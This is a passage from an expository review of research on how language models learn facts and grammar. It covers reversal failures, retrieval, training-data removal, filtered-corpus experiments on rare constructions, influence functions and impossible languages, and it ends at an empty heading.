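GPT-4 and similar models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. To compare learning from a prompt fairly with learning from fine-tuning, researchers have to supply the same information in both cases. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on Berglund's celebrity sentences or put all of them in the prompt, then had it choose among four names for each description. The model was almost always right with the sentences in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. With neither, it scored near chance, so it had not already learned these facts.

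Guessing among four names would give 25%, so a failure to learn the link between names and descriptions doesn't fully explain a score near zero. The fine-tuned model always favored names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question. Its score therefore reflects both the missing link and a learned bias about which names can end a sentence.

The team then used the model's success in context to improve its fine-tuning. They prompted a model to write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training sentences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. After this fine-tuning, the model answered reversed questions about as well as it did with all the training sentences in its prompt. The added sentences only stated explicitly what the original ones implied.

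Fine-tuning doesn't always fail on reversals. In another test, the researchers spread facts about 110 real categories, such as dogs and mammals, over 2,200 short articles and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that "dogs" became "gruds". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did better than chance on reversed facts. Related facts probably helped, because a model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can associate eagles with birds without reversing anything.

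On some inferences, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The model's score with the articles in the prompt also fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. So although nonsense words guard best against prior knowledge, they can make a model look less capable than it is.

### Putting the original sentence back

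Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, connect these failures to Tolman's experiments with rats. They trained transformers from random weights, so the networks had no earlier knowledge. The data contained 20,000 facts, covering 20 relations for each of 1,000 invented entities. Every fact appeared in one direction, and all but 200 also appeared in reverse, so the networks had 19,800 examples of facts that work both ways.

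The team tested the remaining 200 facts under four conditions, which they illustrate with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle":

| Question | Sentence in the input | Sentence not in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Mostly right | Almost always wrong |

The networks could recall the fact, and they could reverse a fact when they didn't have to recall it, but they couldn't do both together. Training on thousands of reversed pairs didn't teach them to do so. The training data contained both directions of each pair, so a network could get every pair right by storing the two directions separately.

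Next, the researchers gave the networks a kind of memory for past texts by adding documents to each input, in both training and testing. One was the original document that stated the relevant fact, and several others were irrelevant. The networks now answered the reversed questions well. The original document still stated the fact in its original order, so the networks had to reverse it themselves. The improvement disappeared when all the added documents were irrelevant, so the extra text alone didn't cause it.

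Networks also have to learn how to use a retrieved sentence. One eighth of the ordinary training examples showed a fact together with its reverse. When the researchers left these examples out, networks with retrieval got only about 12% of the reversed questions right.

A second task shows that the problem extends beyond word order. The researchers made 4,096 codebooks, each assigning code symbols to the same 40 input symbols. Some entries appeared in a codebook's definition but never in an encoded message. The networks could recite these entries, and could use them when the definition was in the input, but they could almost never encode a message with them from memory. Retrieving the definition solved this problem too, but again only after suitable training. Without training examples that paired a definition with a message, the score was about 6%.

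The third task was a maze. Tolman had also described rats that walked past food and water when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and later went straight to whichever they needed. Lampinen's team trained agents to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze, then tested them on the other five, which they had often passed. Retrieving earlier runs through the maze helped, but the agents still did much worse than on the first 15. Following a long route from memory is presumably harder than reversing a sentence.

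In all these tests the researchers chose the relevant documents themselves. A practical system would have to find them, a problem Lampinen and colleagues deliberately did not address. They suggest that animals solve it with episodic memory, memory for particular events. The evidence from rats is mixed, since damage to the hippocampus impaired latent learning in some studies but not in others.

### Removing real documents

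Real facts reach a language model through many documents, which state them in different ways or only hint at them. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed some of these documents and repeated part of the training. They used two sizes of OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its training text and copies of its weights from many points in training. The experiment had three steps:

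1. Find facts that the model first gets right at one of these points and keeps getting right afterwards.
2. Search the stretch of training text just before that point for documents that mention both parts of the fact, such as "France" and "Paris".
3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length, and train on that stretch again.

They also repeated the training with nothing changed. This control matters because the same text and starting weights didn't always give the same result, apparently due to small variations that arise when many processors share the work.

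After the researchers removed the documents that mentioned both names, accuracy fell but stayed between 31 and 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer, so the model had still learned many of the facts. Removing every document that mentioned either name prevented the learning. But this replaced between 17% and 44% of the documents, compared with at most 5% in the milder version, and removing every document that mentions France from that stretch of training takes out much more than the name of its capital. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either version, so the removals had not simply damaged the model.

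Exam questions often have no two names to search for, so the team used a keyword search and replaced the 1,000 best-matching documents for each question. In a separate experiment, they did the reverse. They took questions that the model would first get right in the next stretch of training and moved the matching documents forward. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three sets of questions. Always choosing the most common answer would score between 25% and 28%.

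| Questions and model size | Unchanged | Documents removed | Unchanged | Documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 billion weights | 89.8 | 76.0 | 21.3 | 29.1 |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| OpenBookQA, 1 billion | 88.7 | 70.2 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| OpenBookQA, 7 billion | 78.0 | 65.3 | 14.9 | 34.5 |
| SciQ, 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 | 20.4 | 47.1 |
| SciQ, 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 | 11.9 | 59.4 |

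The two "unchanged" columns differ because the researchers tested removals on questions that the model had just learned and additions on questions that it still got wrong. Every removal lowered the score and every addition raised it, so the documents contributed to learning. But the models got about half or more of the questions right after most removals, and at least 40% wrong after every addition. Two of the three additions left the smaller model close to or below the score for always choosing the most common answer.

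Some facts may have survived because the model learned them from earlier text or pieced them together from documents that never state them. The search was also imprecise. GPT-5 judged that between 10% and 61% of the matched documents contained enough information for a correct answer, depending on the questions and the search method. The search may also have missed documents that state a fact in unusual words. Researchers who remove a grammatical construction from training text face the same difficulty, since other sentences may give indirect evidence for it.

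### One passage, seen once

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, changed a single row of training text, whereas Nadkarni's team changed thousands of documents at a time. They trained 32 small language models with the GPT-2 design and 124 million weights, four from each of eight seeds. The four versions from each seed were identical for the first 200 of 9,536 training steps. At that point, the researchers replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the current batch in three of the four versions. In the first, the new row contained a passage about Jimmie Nicol, a real person who stood in for the Beatles' drummer in 1964. In the second, it contained a passage of the same length about Gizmo Harrington, an invented session pianist for the band. In the third, it contained random characters. The fourth version kept its original row.

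To measure learning, they compared how well the Nicol and Harrington versions predicted each passage. The figures below are the advantage of the version that had read the passage, in nats per token. (A nat is the unit of the loss when it uses natural logarithms.)

| Passage | After 50 steps | At the end | Smallest effect the final test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington (invented) | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
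| Nicol (real) | 0.044 | −0.009 | 0.079 |

An advantage of 0.039 means the model gave each correct token about 4% more probability on average. These gains multiply over the passage's 194 tokens, so the whole text became about 1,900 times as probable. The effect appeared in all eight seeds for both passages, but by the end of training neither difference was statistically significant.

The fading is convincing for the Harrington passage, because the final test would probably have detected an effect of the original size. The test for the Nicol passage was too imprecise to rule out an advantage of 0.044 lasting to the end. These comparisons were also exploratory, whereas the researchers had planned their main test in advance and used a different measure for it.

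The choice of control mattered because replacing any row slightly changes the course of training. By the end, one group of models with a new row differed from those that kept the original row by a statistically significant 0.052 nats on a passage it had not been trained on. Comparing two versions that both received a new row removes this shared effect.

The weights changed in the opposite way from the predictions, with the gap between the changed and unchanged models growing over time. The gap was still very small fifty steps after the replacement, but by the end it had grown more than a hundredfold, to 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. Random characters moved the weights about as far as the two passages did, so a lasting change in the weights is not evidence that a model remembers what caused it.

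### When to say that a network has learned a fact

Speck and Shepard tested the passage in its original wording. They didn't ask the models who played the piano for the Beatles, so their result measures memory for the text and doesn't show whether the models learned the fact in it. GPT-3 was able to answer new questions about Daphne Barrington, which is a harder test. It failed an even harder one, in which the questions gave her film and asked for her name.

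A claim that a network has learned a fact is more accurate if it includes the cue. After training on "A is B", a network may produce B when given A, but whether it produces A when given B needs a separate test. If learning a fact required success with every form of question, GPT-3 would have learned nothing about her, which is hard to reconcile with its answers to half of the new questions. But if any success were enough, a network that recites a codebook entry but can't use it to encode would count as having learned the code.

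The comparison with latent learning is also limited because Tolman and Honzik gave their rats a reason to use the maze's layout without showing it to them again, whereas retrieval puts the fact back into the input. A right answer then no longer shows that the weights held the fact in a usable form. The codebook task is closer to the rats' situation because the question names the codebook, which is enough for the network to recite the definition. If researchers let the network write out the definition before encoding the message, it could probably supply the missing entry itself. This would be harder with "Who taught Aristotle?", because the network needs the answer, "Plato", as the cue to recall the sentence.

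## Grammar learned after example sentences are removed

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun such as "days", and they reject "a five beautiful days". Such phrases are rare, so it isn't obvious how people learn this. They might rely on direct evidence (sentences that contain the construction) or indirect evidence (other sentences from which the construction might be inferred). Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky have argued that people master constructions they have never heard, and must therefore be born with some knowledge of grammar. That argument would be weaker if a network with no built-in grammar could infer a construction from indirect evidence alone.

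Nobody can keep a construction out of everything a child hears. Researchers can keep it out of a network's training text, much as Wood kept other objects out of a chick's box. The method, filtered-corpus training, has five steps:

1. Choose a construction and write a filter, a program that finds the sentences containing it.
2. Delete those sentences from the training text, or corpus.
3. Train a new network from random weights on what remains.
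4. Train comparison networks of the same design, one on the full corpus and one on a corpus that has lost an equal amount of random text.
5. Test all the networks on minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not.

Multiplying a language model's predictions for the separate words gives the probability of the whole sentence. The model passes a minimal pair if

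log P(grammatical sentence) > log P(ungrammatical sentence)

Random guessing would score 50%. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so a difference in their probabilities depends less on the topic or on how common the words are.

### A beautiful five days

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) applied this method to phrases made of "a" or "an", an adjective, a numeral and a plural noun. Their corpus held 100 million words of conversation, film subtitles, children's books, encyclopedia articles and other text. Using a filter, they found 2,448 such phrases, about one in every 4,700 utterances. They trained three transformers with different seeds on each version of the corpus.

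The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. A network had to score each phrase above four corrupted versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The versions differ in length, and filtering changes how often words occur, so Misra and Mahowald corrected for both:

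score = [log P(phrase | words before it) − log Q(phrase)] / length

Here Q(phrase) is the product of how frequent the separate words are in the corpus.

Networks trained on the full corpus got about 70% of the phrases right, and those trained with every detected example removed got 47%. Each correct phrase was compared with four others, so random scores would rank it highest 20% of the time. The filtered networks did far better than that. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent even though they all involve the same correct phrase. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

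A filter that misses examples would undermine the result, so the researchers checked theirs against sentences they had labelled by hand. The first version found 29 of 49 examples, the second found 18 of 24, and the final one found 17 of 18. The researchers also rearranged 300 of the phrases into a word order that English doesn't allow, to test whether the networks would learn it from so few examples. The networks' scores hardly changed, so a few hundred missed phrases probably don't explain the 47%.

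In a further control, they reordered the words in all the phrases, changing "a massive 108 years", for example, to "108 massive a years". Networks trained on this corpus scored 37% on the new order, which appeared in it more than two thousand times. The filtered networks scored higher on the English order even though their training corpus had no examples of it, so something in the rest of the corpus must help them learn it.

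To find out what else the models could have learned the grammar from, Misra and Mahowald removed related phrases as well as the original example sentences. They added other text to each corpus to keep its size the same.

| Also removed | Example | Number removed | Effect on the unseen phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern after words such as "the" | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
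| "A few", "a couple" or "a dozen" with a plural noun | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large |
| Those, and plural measurements with a singular verb | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
| Enough adjectives after "a" to make them no more common there than numerals | "a good idea" | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text without any of these | | 571,874 | Small |

In the measurement phrases, as in "a beautiful five days", several things count as one unit, which can then take "a" or a singular verb. Removing the measurement phrases made the unseen phrases 36.5% less probable on average, while removing a much larger amount of random text had little effect.

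The effect of the adjectives is less interesting because adjectives follow "a" or "an" 14.6 times as often as numerals do, so a learner could favour "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days" without any notion of a unit. The simple four-word model was also sensitive to this change, though hardly to the others. The evidence about measurements also has a gap, because in these ablations the researchers measured how probable the correct phrases were, but not whether they still scored above the corrupted versions, which may have become less probable too.

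Networks trained without examples of phrases like "a beautiful five days" still learned a restriction on which adjectives can appear in them. "A blue five pencils" sounds wrong because each pencil is blue separately, whereas five days can be beautiful as a whole. Networks trained on the full text and on the filtered text both gave low scores to phrases with adjectives like "blue", as people do.

When some examples stayed in the corpus, their variety mattered. Misra and Mahowald split the phrases into two halves of 1,224 each, one with a wide range of words and one dominated by repeated phrases such as "a great many things". The varied half usually led to higher scores for new phrases. The amount of direct evidence can't explain this difference, since the halves were equal in size.

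### Fifteen constructions

A single construction may not be representative. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) wrote 15 filters for a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million words. They tested the networks on BLiMP, a public collection of 67,000 minimal pairs. One pair contrasts "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" with "A sketch of lights don't appear". A learner that matches the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly choose the second. The filter for this construction removed every sentence whose subject contained a prepositional phrase like "of lights", but kept sentences with one in the object, such as "She drew a sketch of lights". A network could therefore still learn from those sentences that "sketch" is the main noun, and learn from others that verbs agree with their subject.

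The researchers cut all the corpora, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million sentences. They trained five transformers on each, and five LSTMs, an older design that reads a text word by word and carries a summary forward. On the pairs that a filter targeted, accuracy fell by an average of only 4.6 points for transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs. The averages hide large differences, though:

| What the filter removed | Change for transformers | Change for LSTMs |
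|---|---|---|
| Subjects such as "a sketch of lights" | −7.9 | −23.2 |
| "Ever" and similar words after "only" | −29.3 | −6.9 |

Neither architecture was reliably better overall, but they evidently differ in which constructions they can infer.

Accuracy can also stay the same when direct evidence contributes a lot. Suppose the network trained on the full corpus gives the grammatical sentence a log-probability 5 higher than the ungrammatical one. If filtering reduces this margin to 2, the network still prefers the grammatical sentence, but the same reduction from a margin of 1 would leave it at −2, and the network would choose wrongly. Patil and colleagues found that filtering generally shrank the margins, and that accuracy changed little where the full network's margins were large.

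Some of the small drops mean little because the networks trained on unfiltered text had never learned the construction. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, rescored Patil's unfiltered transformers on most of the same pairs. The transformers scored below chance (50%) on some constructions, with 47% on pairs such as "It's herself who Karen criticized" against "It's herself who criticized Karen", and 33% on pairs such as "Should I ever join?" against "I should ever join". Three of the 15 filters also removed a construction only when it contained particular words. With such a filter, a network still trains on thousands of sentences in which verbs agree with other nouns, so its task is easier when "dress" first appears as a subject.

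### A wider filter and more text

Filtering can do much more damage when networks train on more text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They filtered out examples of four phenomena, including question word order ("Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?") and words such as "anymore" that need a negative or similar context. Each cell gives two accuracies in per cent, the first after training on the full corpus and the second after training on the filtered one.

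| Training tokens | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" |
|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 34.0 / 18.0 | 21.8 / 12.6 |
| 130 million | 41.0 / 26.0 | 22.0 / 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 73.0 / 46.0 | 39.3 / 27.8 |
| 5.6 billion | 86.0 / 54.0 | 58.7 / 44.5 |

With the two largest corpora, filtering reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four phenomena. The exception was the contrast between "There are few cars" and "There are all cars", and Sindlinger and colleagues suspect their filter missed some sentences of this kind.

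These results don't necessarily contradict Patil's, because the two filters removed different sentences. Patil's team removed "ever" after "only" and kept it after "not", whereas Sindlinger's team tried to remove every sentence in which a word like "ever" had a suitable context. The more broadly a researcher defines the construction, the less indirect evidence remains, so a claim that a network learned it without direct evidence applies only to the filter used. Sindlinger's team trained one network per condition and had only 100 pairs for "anymore", so the exact figures are uncertain.

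### Learning what not to say

A learner also has to reject some sentences that follow a familiar pattern. English speakers accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting", though most have probably never heard either verb in the passive. Adults seldom tell children that a sentence is ungrammatical, so children have to infer this from other sentences.

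Leong and Linzen (2026), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, tested two accounts of this evidence. According to the entrenchment account, a verb sounds wrong in the passive if learners often encounter it in the active but rarely in the passive. According to the affectedness account, the passive suits verbs for actions that change their object, unlike "lasted" in "The meeting lasted an hour." Verbs that don't affect their objects are also rare in the passive, so researchers can't use ordinary English alone to distinguish the two accounts.

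The researchers first checked whether their networks, trained on 100 million words of web text, rated passive sentences as people do. They defined the "passive drop" as the rating of an active sentence minus the rating of its passive version, and used log-probabilities as the networks' ratings. Across 28 verbs, the networks' passive drops correlated closely with people's (r = 0.91). The correlation was only 0.42 for 475 verbs from an earlier study, whose human ratings were less consistent.

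To test entrenchment, the researchers made ordinary verbs as rare in the passive as verbs that resist it. The corpus had 3,279 active and 1,146 passive uses of "drop", compared with 723 and 4 of "last". The researchers deleted all but 18 of the passives of "drop", and a few active sentences, until its ratio of active to passive matched that of "last". They did this for 12 pairs of verbs. The ordinary verb's passive drop, meaning the fall in log-probability from active to passive sentences, always grew by 2 to 4 points, while that of other verbs didn't change significantly. But it seldom reached the level of the resistant verb, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. Errors in the filter used to find passives are unlikely to account for the result. Hand checks found that it missed 24 of 500 probable passives and wrongly labelled 10 of 500 sentences as passive.

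To test the effect of affectedness, Leong and Linzen replaced verbs in active sentences. In one corpus, for example, a pilot "lasted" a loose bomb into the water instead of dropping it. Passives of "cost" and "resemble" then became more acceptable, but passives of "last" did not, perhaps because they had changed less than 10% of the occurrences of "last".

A third experiment added an invented verb to as many as 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. The more often the verb appeared, the larger its passive drop became, as entrenchment predicts. The drop was slightly larger for a verb used like "robbed" in "The thief robbed the jewelry store" than for one used like "bordered" in "The property bordered the national park" (p = .049). Leong and Linzen count this as support for affectedness, but affectedness predicts a smaller drop for the verb used like "robbed", and the two conditions used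 different test sentences. The support for affectedness therefore comes only from the replaced verbs.

Under entrenchment, every use of a verb is evidence against the forms in which it never appears. Under a rival account, preemption, sentences count more if the speaker could have used the missing form but chose another. For example, children sometimes say things like "Mom laughed the baby" and later stop. According to preemption, they stop because they hear "Mom made the baby laugh", whereas under entrenchment, hearing "The baby laughed" would help them stop just as much.

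Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, tested preemption against entrenchment using 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For "laugh", they removed the 99 sentences like "made the baby laugh" from one corpus and 99 other sentences with "laugh" from another. They did the same for five more verbs, then compared the probabilities that networks trained on each corpus gave to errors such as "Tommy laughed Mary". If preemption is right, these errors should be more probable in networks trained without sentences like "made the baby laugh". If only the number of times a verb is used matters, as entrenchment holds, the two corpora should give the same result.

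For most of the verbs, the networks assigned the errors a lower probability when trained without the "made" sentences, which neither account predicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks used these sentences as evidence for the error. Verbs like "boil" occur in both patterns ("She boiled the water", "She got the water to boil"), so a network could learn that a verb found in one pattern can also occur in the other. When the researchers removed all 7,452 sentences of this kind, for every verb, the results shifted weakly towards preemption, perhaps because this also removed the link between the patterns.

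They also tracked the loss during training. Just after a network processed a sentence such as "made the baby laugh", its losses on "Tommy made Mary laugh" and "Tommy laughed Mary" tended to move in the same direction. This is weaker support for their explanation, because the two test sentences share most of their words, and anything that makes "laugh" more probable could lower both losses. Networks trained on the full corpus correctly gave "Tommy made Mary laugh" the higher probability, but it is still unclear what they learned this from.

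### Searching for the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might help before they could remove them. Dai and colleagues let a calculation pick the sentences. An influence function estimates how much a network's output would change if one sentence had been missing from training, which saves retraining the network once for each of 2.4 million sentences:

change in f without sentence i ≈ (1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

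Here f is a loss that is low when the network clearly favours the grammatical sentences in a set of minimal pairs, and N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ gives how fast the loss on sentence i changes with each weight, and q gives the same for f. If the two vectors point in similar directions, a training step on sentence i also improves the network's performance on the minimal pairs. H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, which determines how far the weights would shift if sentence i were removed. For a network with 67 million weights, H has about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

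For each of Patil's 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues ranked the training sentences by influence and set aside the ones that matched Patil's filters. They then retrained the network without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. They tested the networks on minimal pairs they had not used in the ranking.

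Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, for all 15 phenomena and all five starting networks. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences whose vocabulary best matched the test lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones, so shared words aren't the main reason for the loss. Removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on the others.

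Many of the influential sentences make sense as indirect evidence. In one test pair, the correct sentence has "themselves" instead of "itself" after "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate". One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the same agreement in a simpler structure. Where the researchers could compare structure, influential sentences met part of a filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

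Other sentences classed as indirect evidence were effectively direct. "Those products" counted as indirect evidence for agreement in phrases like "this sketch" because "products" wasn't on the list of test nouns. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how often this happened. They also left the direct evidence in the corpus, so their experiment shows that indirect evidence contributes to learning, but not that it would be enough on its own. Since the ranking and the test used sentences built from the same templates, some influential sentences may have helped the networks learn a quirk of the templates rather than the grammar. The largest drops were generally on phenomena the networks had barely learned, where such quirks could matter most.

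Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions identify the training sentences that taught a network a construction. They took minimal pairs that a network passed after training on the full corpus but failed after training on the filtered one. The deleted sentences had probably made the difference, so an accurate influence function should rank them near the top. Among the ten most influential sentences for each pair, the best method found that up to 86% contained the construction in "There are few cars", but at most 51% did for "anymore" and for question word order, and 30% for "himself" and similar words. A plain word search reached 100% for "himself".

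Many of the remaining sentences contained something relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". These sentences could be indirect evidence or near misses, and ranking them can't show which. Retraining without them can, at least for a large group. Retraining showed that Dai's 60,000 sentences mattered as a group, which is better evidence than a plausible-looking top ten, though it doesn't show that any single sentence mattered.

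### Adding examples

If missing evidence is the reason a network fails on a construction, adding examples should help. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, took the nine sets of BLiMP pairs on which a small GPT-2 network scored below 50% after training on 100 million tokens. For each set, they replaced 1% of the corpus with text from another language model, which they had told to work the construction into stories and articles. The new text contained about 3,000 examples. Accuracy improved for eight of the nine sets. These are four of them, in per cent:

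| Minimal pair | No added text | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" / "… criticized Karen" | 37.2 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 |
| "Only those doctors who Karla respects ever …" / "Those doctors who only Karla respects ever …" | 20.9 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 |
| "Should I ever join?" / "I should ever join" | 30.8 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" / "… herself" | 49.0 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 |

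A control network that received 1% of untargeted artificial text showed no comparable gains. For the first pair, about 30 examples were enough to raise the score above the 49.6% scored by Llama-3 70B, which Meta trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that scarce data is the main obstacle for eight of the nine sets. This is convincing for the four that ended above 60%, but less so for the other four, two of which ended at about 52% and two below 50%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 20.9% means that something else about the sentences, such as a more common word order, must make the wrong ones more probable. The added text may have worked by offsetting this. The added examples also followed the same templates as the test, so showing that the network learned the rule would require testing it on sentences built differently.

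Success with an unseen construction doesn't imply success with an unseen word. Sindlinger and colleagues recount that in 2024 Oba and colleagues inserted made-up words into training text. Some sentences were direct evidence for the test, such as "___ loves herself" with the new word in the blank. Others were indirect, such as "___ helping the child loves herself". The networks learned from the direct sentences but failed to generalise from the indirect ones. Misra and Mahowald's networks had seen every word in "a beautiful five days" in other sentences and only had to accept a new combination, whereas Oba's had to infer the properties of a new word from the inserted sentences alone.

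### From networks to children

A corpus of 100 million words is close to what a child hears. Leong and Linzen cite estimates that English-speaking children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million by age 13. But a child hears each conversation once, while Misra and Mahowald's networks went through their corpus up to 20 times and Leong and Linzen's up to 50 times, so the networks processed billions of words. Wikipedia and web pages are also poor substitutes for what adults say to a three-year-old. Wang's team used real conversations and only three passes, so theirs is the most realistic test of the group.

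These networks show that a learner without innate grammar can acquire some constructions from indirect evidence, but not that children learn them the same way. Children can see what people are talking about, they want to be understood, and adults often repeat their faulty sentences in corrected form. A network trained only to predict the next word has to rely on how often words occur together, so its sensitivity to frequency is expected. Leong and Linzen accept that meaning could matter more than frequency for people, even though it mattered less in their networks.

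Psychologists have usually looked for preemption one verb at a time, by testing whether hearing "made the baby laugh" discourages people from saying "laughed the baby". Wang and colleagues found a sign of it in their networks only when they removed the sentences for all verbs together. They therefore propose teaching people a small artificial language to test whether what people hear about other verbs affects which errors they avoid.

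## Languages that no people speak

Filtering a corpus shows what a network can learn from the English that remains. Researchers can also rewrite every sentence by a rule that no human language follows, and compare how well networks learn the altered language and the original. They do this to test an objection to using language models in linguistics at all, which Quanta Magazine explains as the complaint that the models learn too well. In a 2023 New York Times essay, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that such models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

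Chomsky holds that children are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn. This limit would explain why languages have so much in common and why children learn them so quickly. If a language model has no such limit, its success with English doesn't help explain why people speak languages like English rather than some other kind. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) quotes an email in which Chomsky compares such a model to a theory of physics that consists of the words "Anything goes". That theory would fit every impossible law of nature as well as every known one.

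The argument rests on the testable claim that models learn both kinds of language equally well. This is a claim about their inductive bias.

### One sentence under three rules

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, made a dozen impossible languages out of English. They wrote a program for each unnatural rule and ran it on every sentence of a corpus. As in the filtering experiments, they trained new networks on the altered corpus and on a control corpus. They tested each network several times during training on new sentences in its own language.

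The table applies three of their rules to one sentence. GPT-2's software splits "bookshelf" into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf", and treats the full stop as a token too.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| None (English) | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Local shuffle: in each group of three tokens, put the third one first | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Partial reversal: insert a marker (R) at a random point and reverse everything after it | He cleans his R . lf he books messy very |
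| Counting: remove the verb's ending and put a marker for singular (S) four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

A marker at a random position is hard to predict in any language. The control for partial reversal therefore has the same markers in the same places but no reversal. The control for the counting rule puts the marker directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf."

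### Perplexity

Kallini and colleagues measured learning mainly by perplexity, which is based on how improbable the network found each token:

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | tokens before it)

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

Suppose a network gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which average 2 bits, so the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of 4 means the network was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens.

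### From one test of agreement to a dozen languages

The New York Times essay supported its claim by linking to one experiment, from Mitchell and Bowers's *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (2020). They trained LSTMs on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, either unchanged or altered in one of three ways from a random point in each sentence. They reversed the rest of the sentence, inserted one word 23 times before the sentence resumed, or replaced every later word with another according to a fixed random list. Then they tested whether the networks still preferred a verb that agreed with its subject. In the repetition test, the inserted word was the wrong form of the verb, as in "The dog bark bark … bark barks", so the network had to track both when the repetition would end and that the subject was singular.

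The networks chose the right form 79.3% of the time in both ordinary English and English with reversal, 73.2% with repetition and 75.6% with replaced words. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the networks lack a human-like bias. That conclusion is too strong for the repetition result. With only a few training runs per language and a standard error of 4.6 points, they could easily have missed a real drop of six points. They also tested the networks only at the end of training, so the networks could have reached the same score on a language that took longer to learn.

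Kallini and colleagues trained five GPT-2 networks on each language and measured their perplexity throughout training. Perplexity was always lower for unshuffled English than for any shuffled version. It was highest for sentences shuffled at random, followed by sentences shuffled in a fixed order that depended on their length. Shuffling within small groups raised perplexity less, and groups of three raised it less than groups of five or ten. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the counting rules made only a minimal difference to perplexity.

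The researchers therefore looked at the counting rules more closely by measuring the surprisal of the marker itself. Networks predicted it best when it came directly after the verb. They also learned to predict it four places later, though less well, and did better when the places were counted in tokens rather than words. When the researchers replaced a network's internal activity for a singular subject with its activity for a plural one, the predicted marker changed to the plural. In all three languages, the information took the same route through the network, from the subject to the last position before the marker. The only difference was that the network trained on the natural rule developed this route earlier in training.

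Kallini and colleagues attribute the preference to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. Information locality helps a network that learns by predicting the next word, and shuffling a sentence destroys much of it. Their results contradict the claim that models learn all languages equally easily, at least for GPT-2. But the gaps were smallest for the counting rules, which are the examples of impossible languages that linguists give most often.

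The two studies' results might differ because of the networks as well as the measures. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 and an LSTM on English, on reversed English and on a language whose negation depended on whether the number of words was odd or even. GPT-2 learned ordinary English best under most conditions, while the LSTM showed little difference. This is weak evidence because there was only one network per condition, but it would fit both earlier results.

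### Counting words or finding phrases

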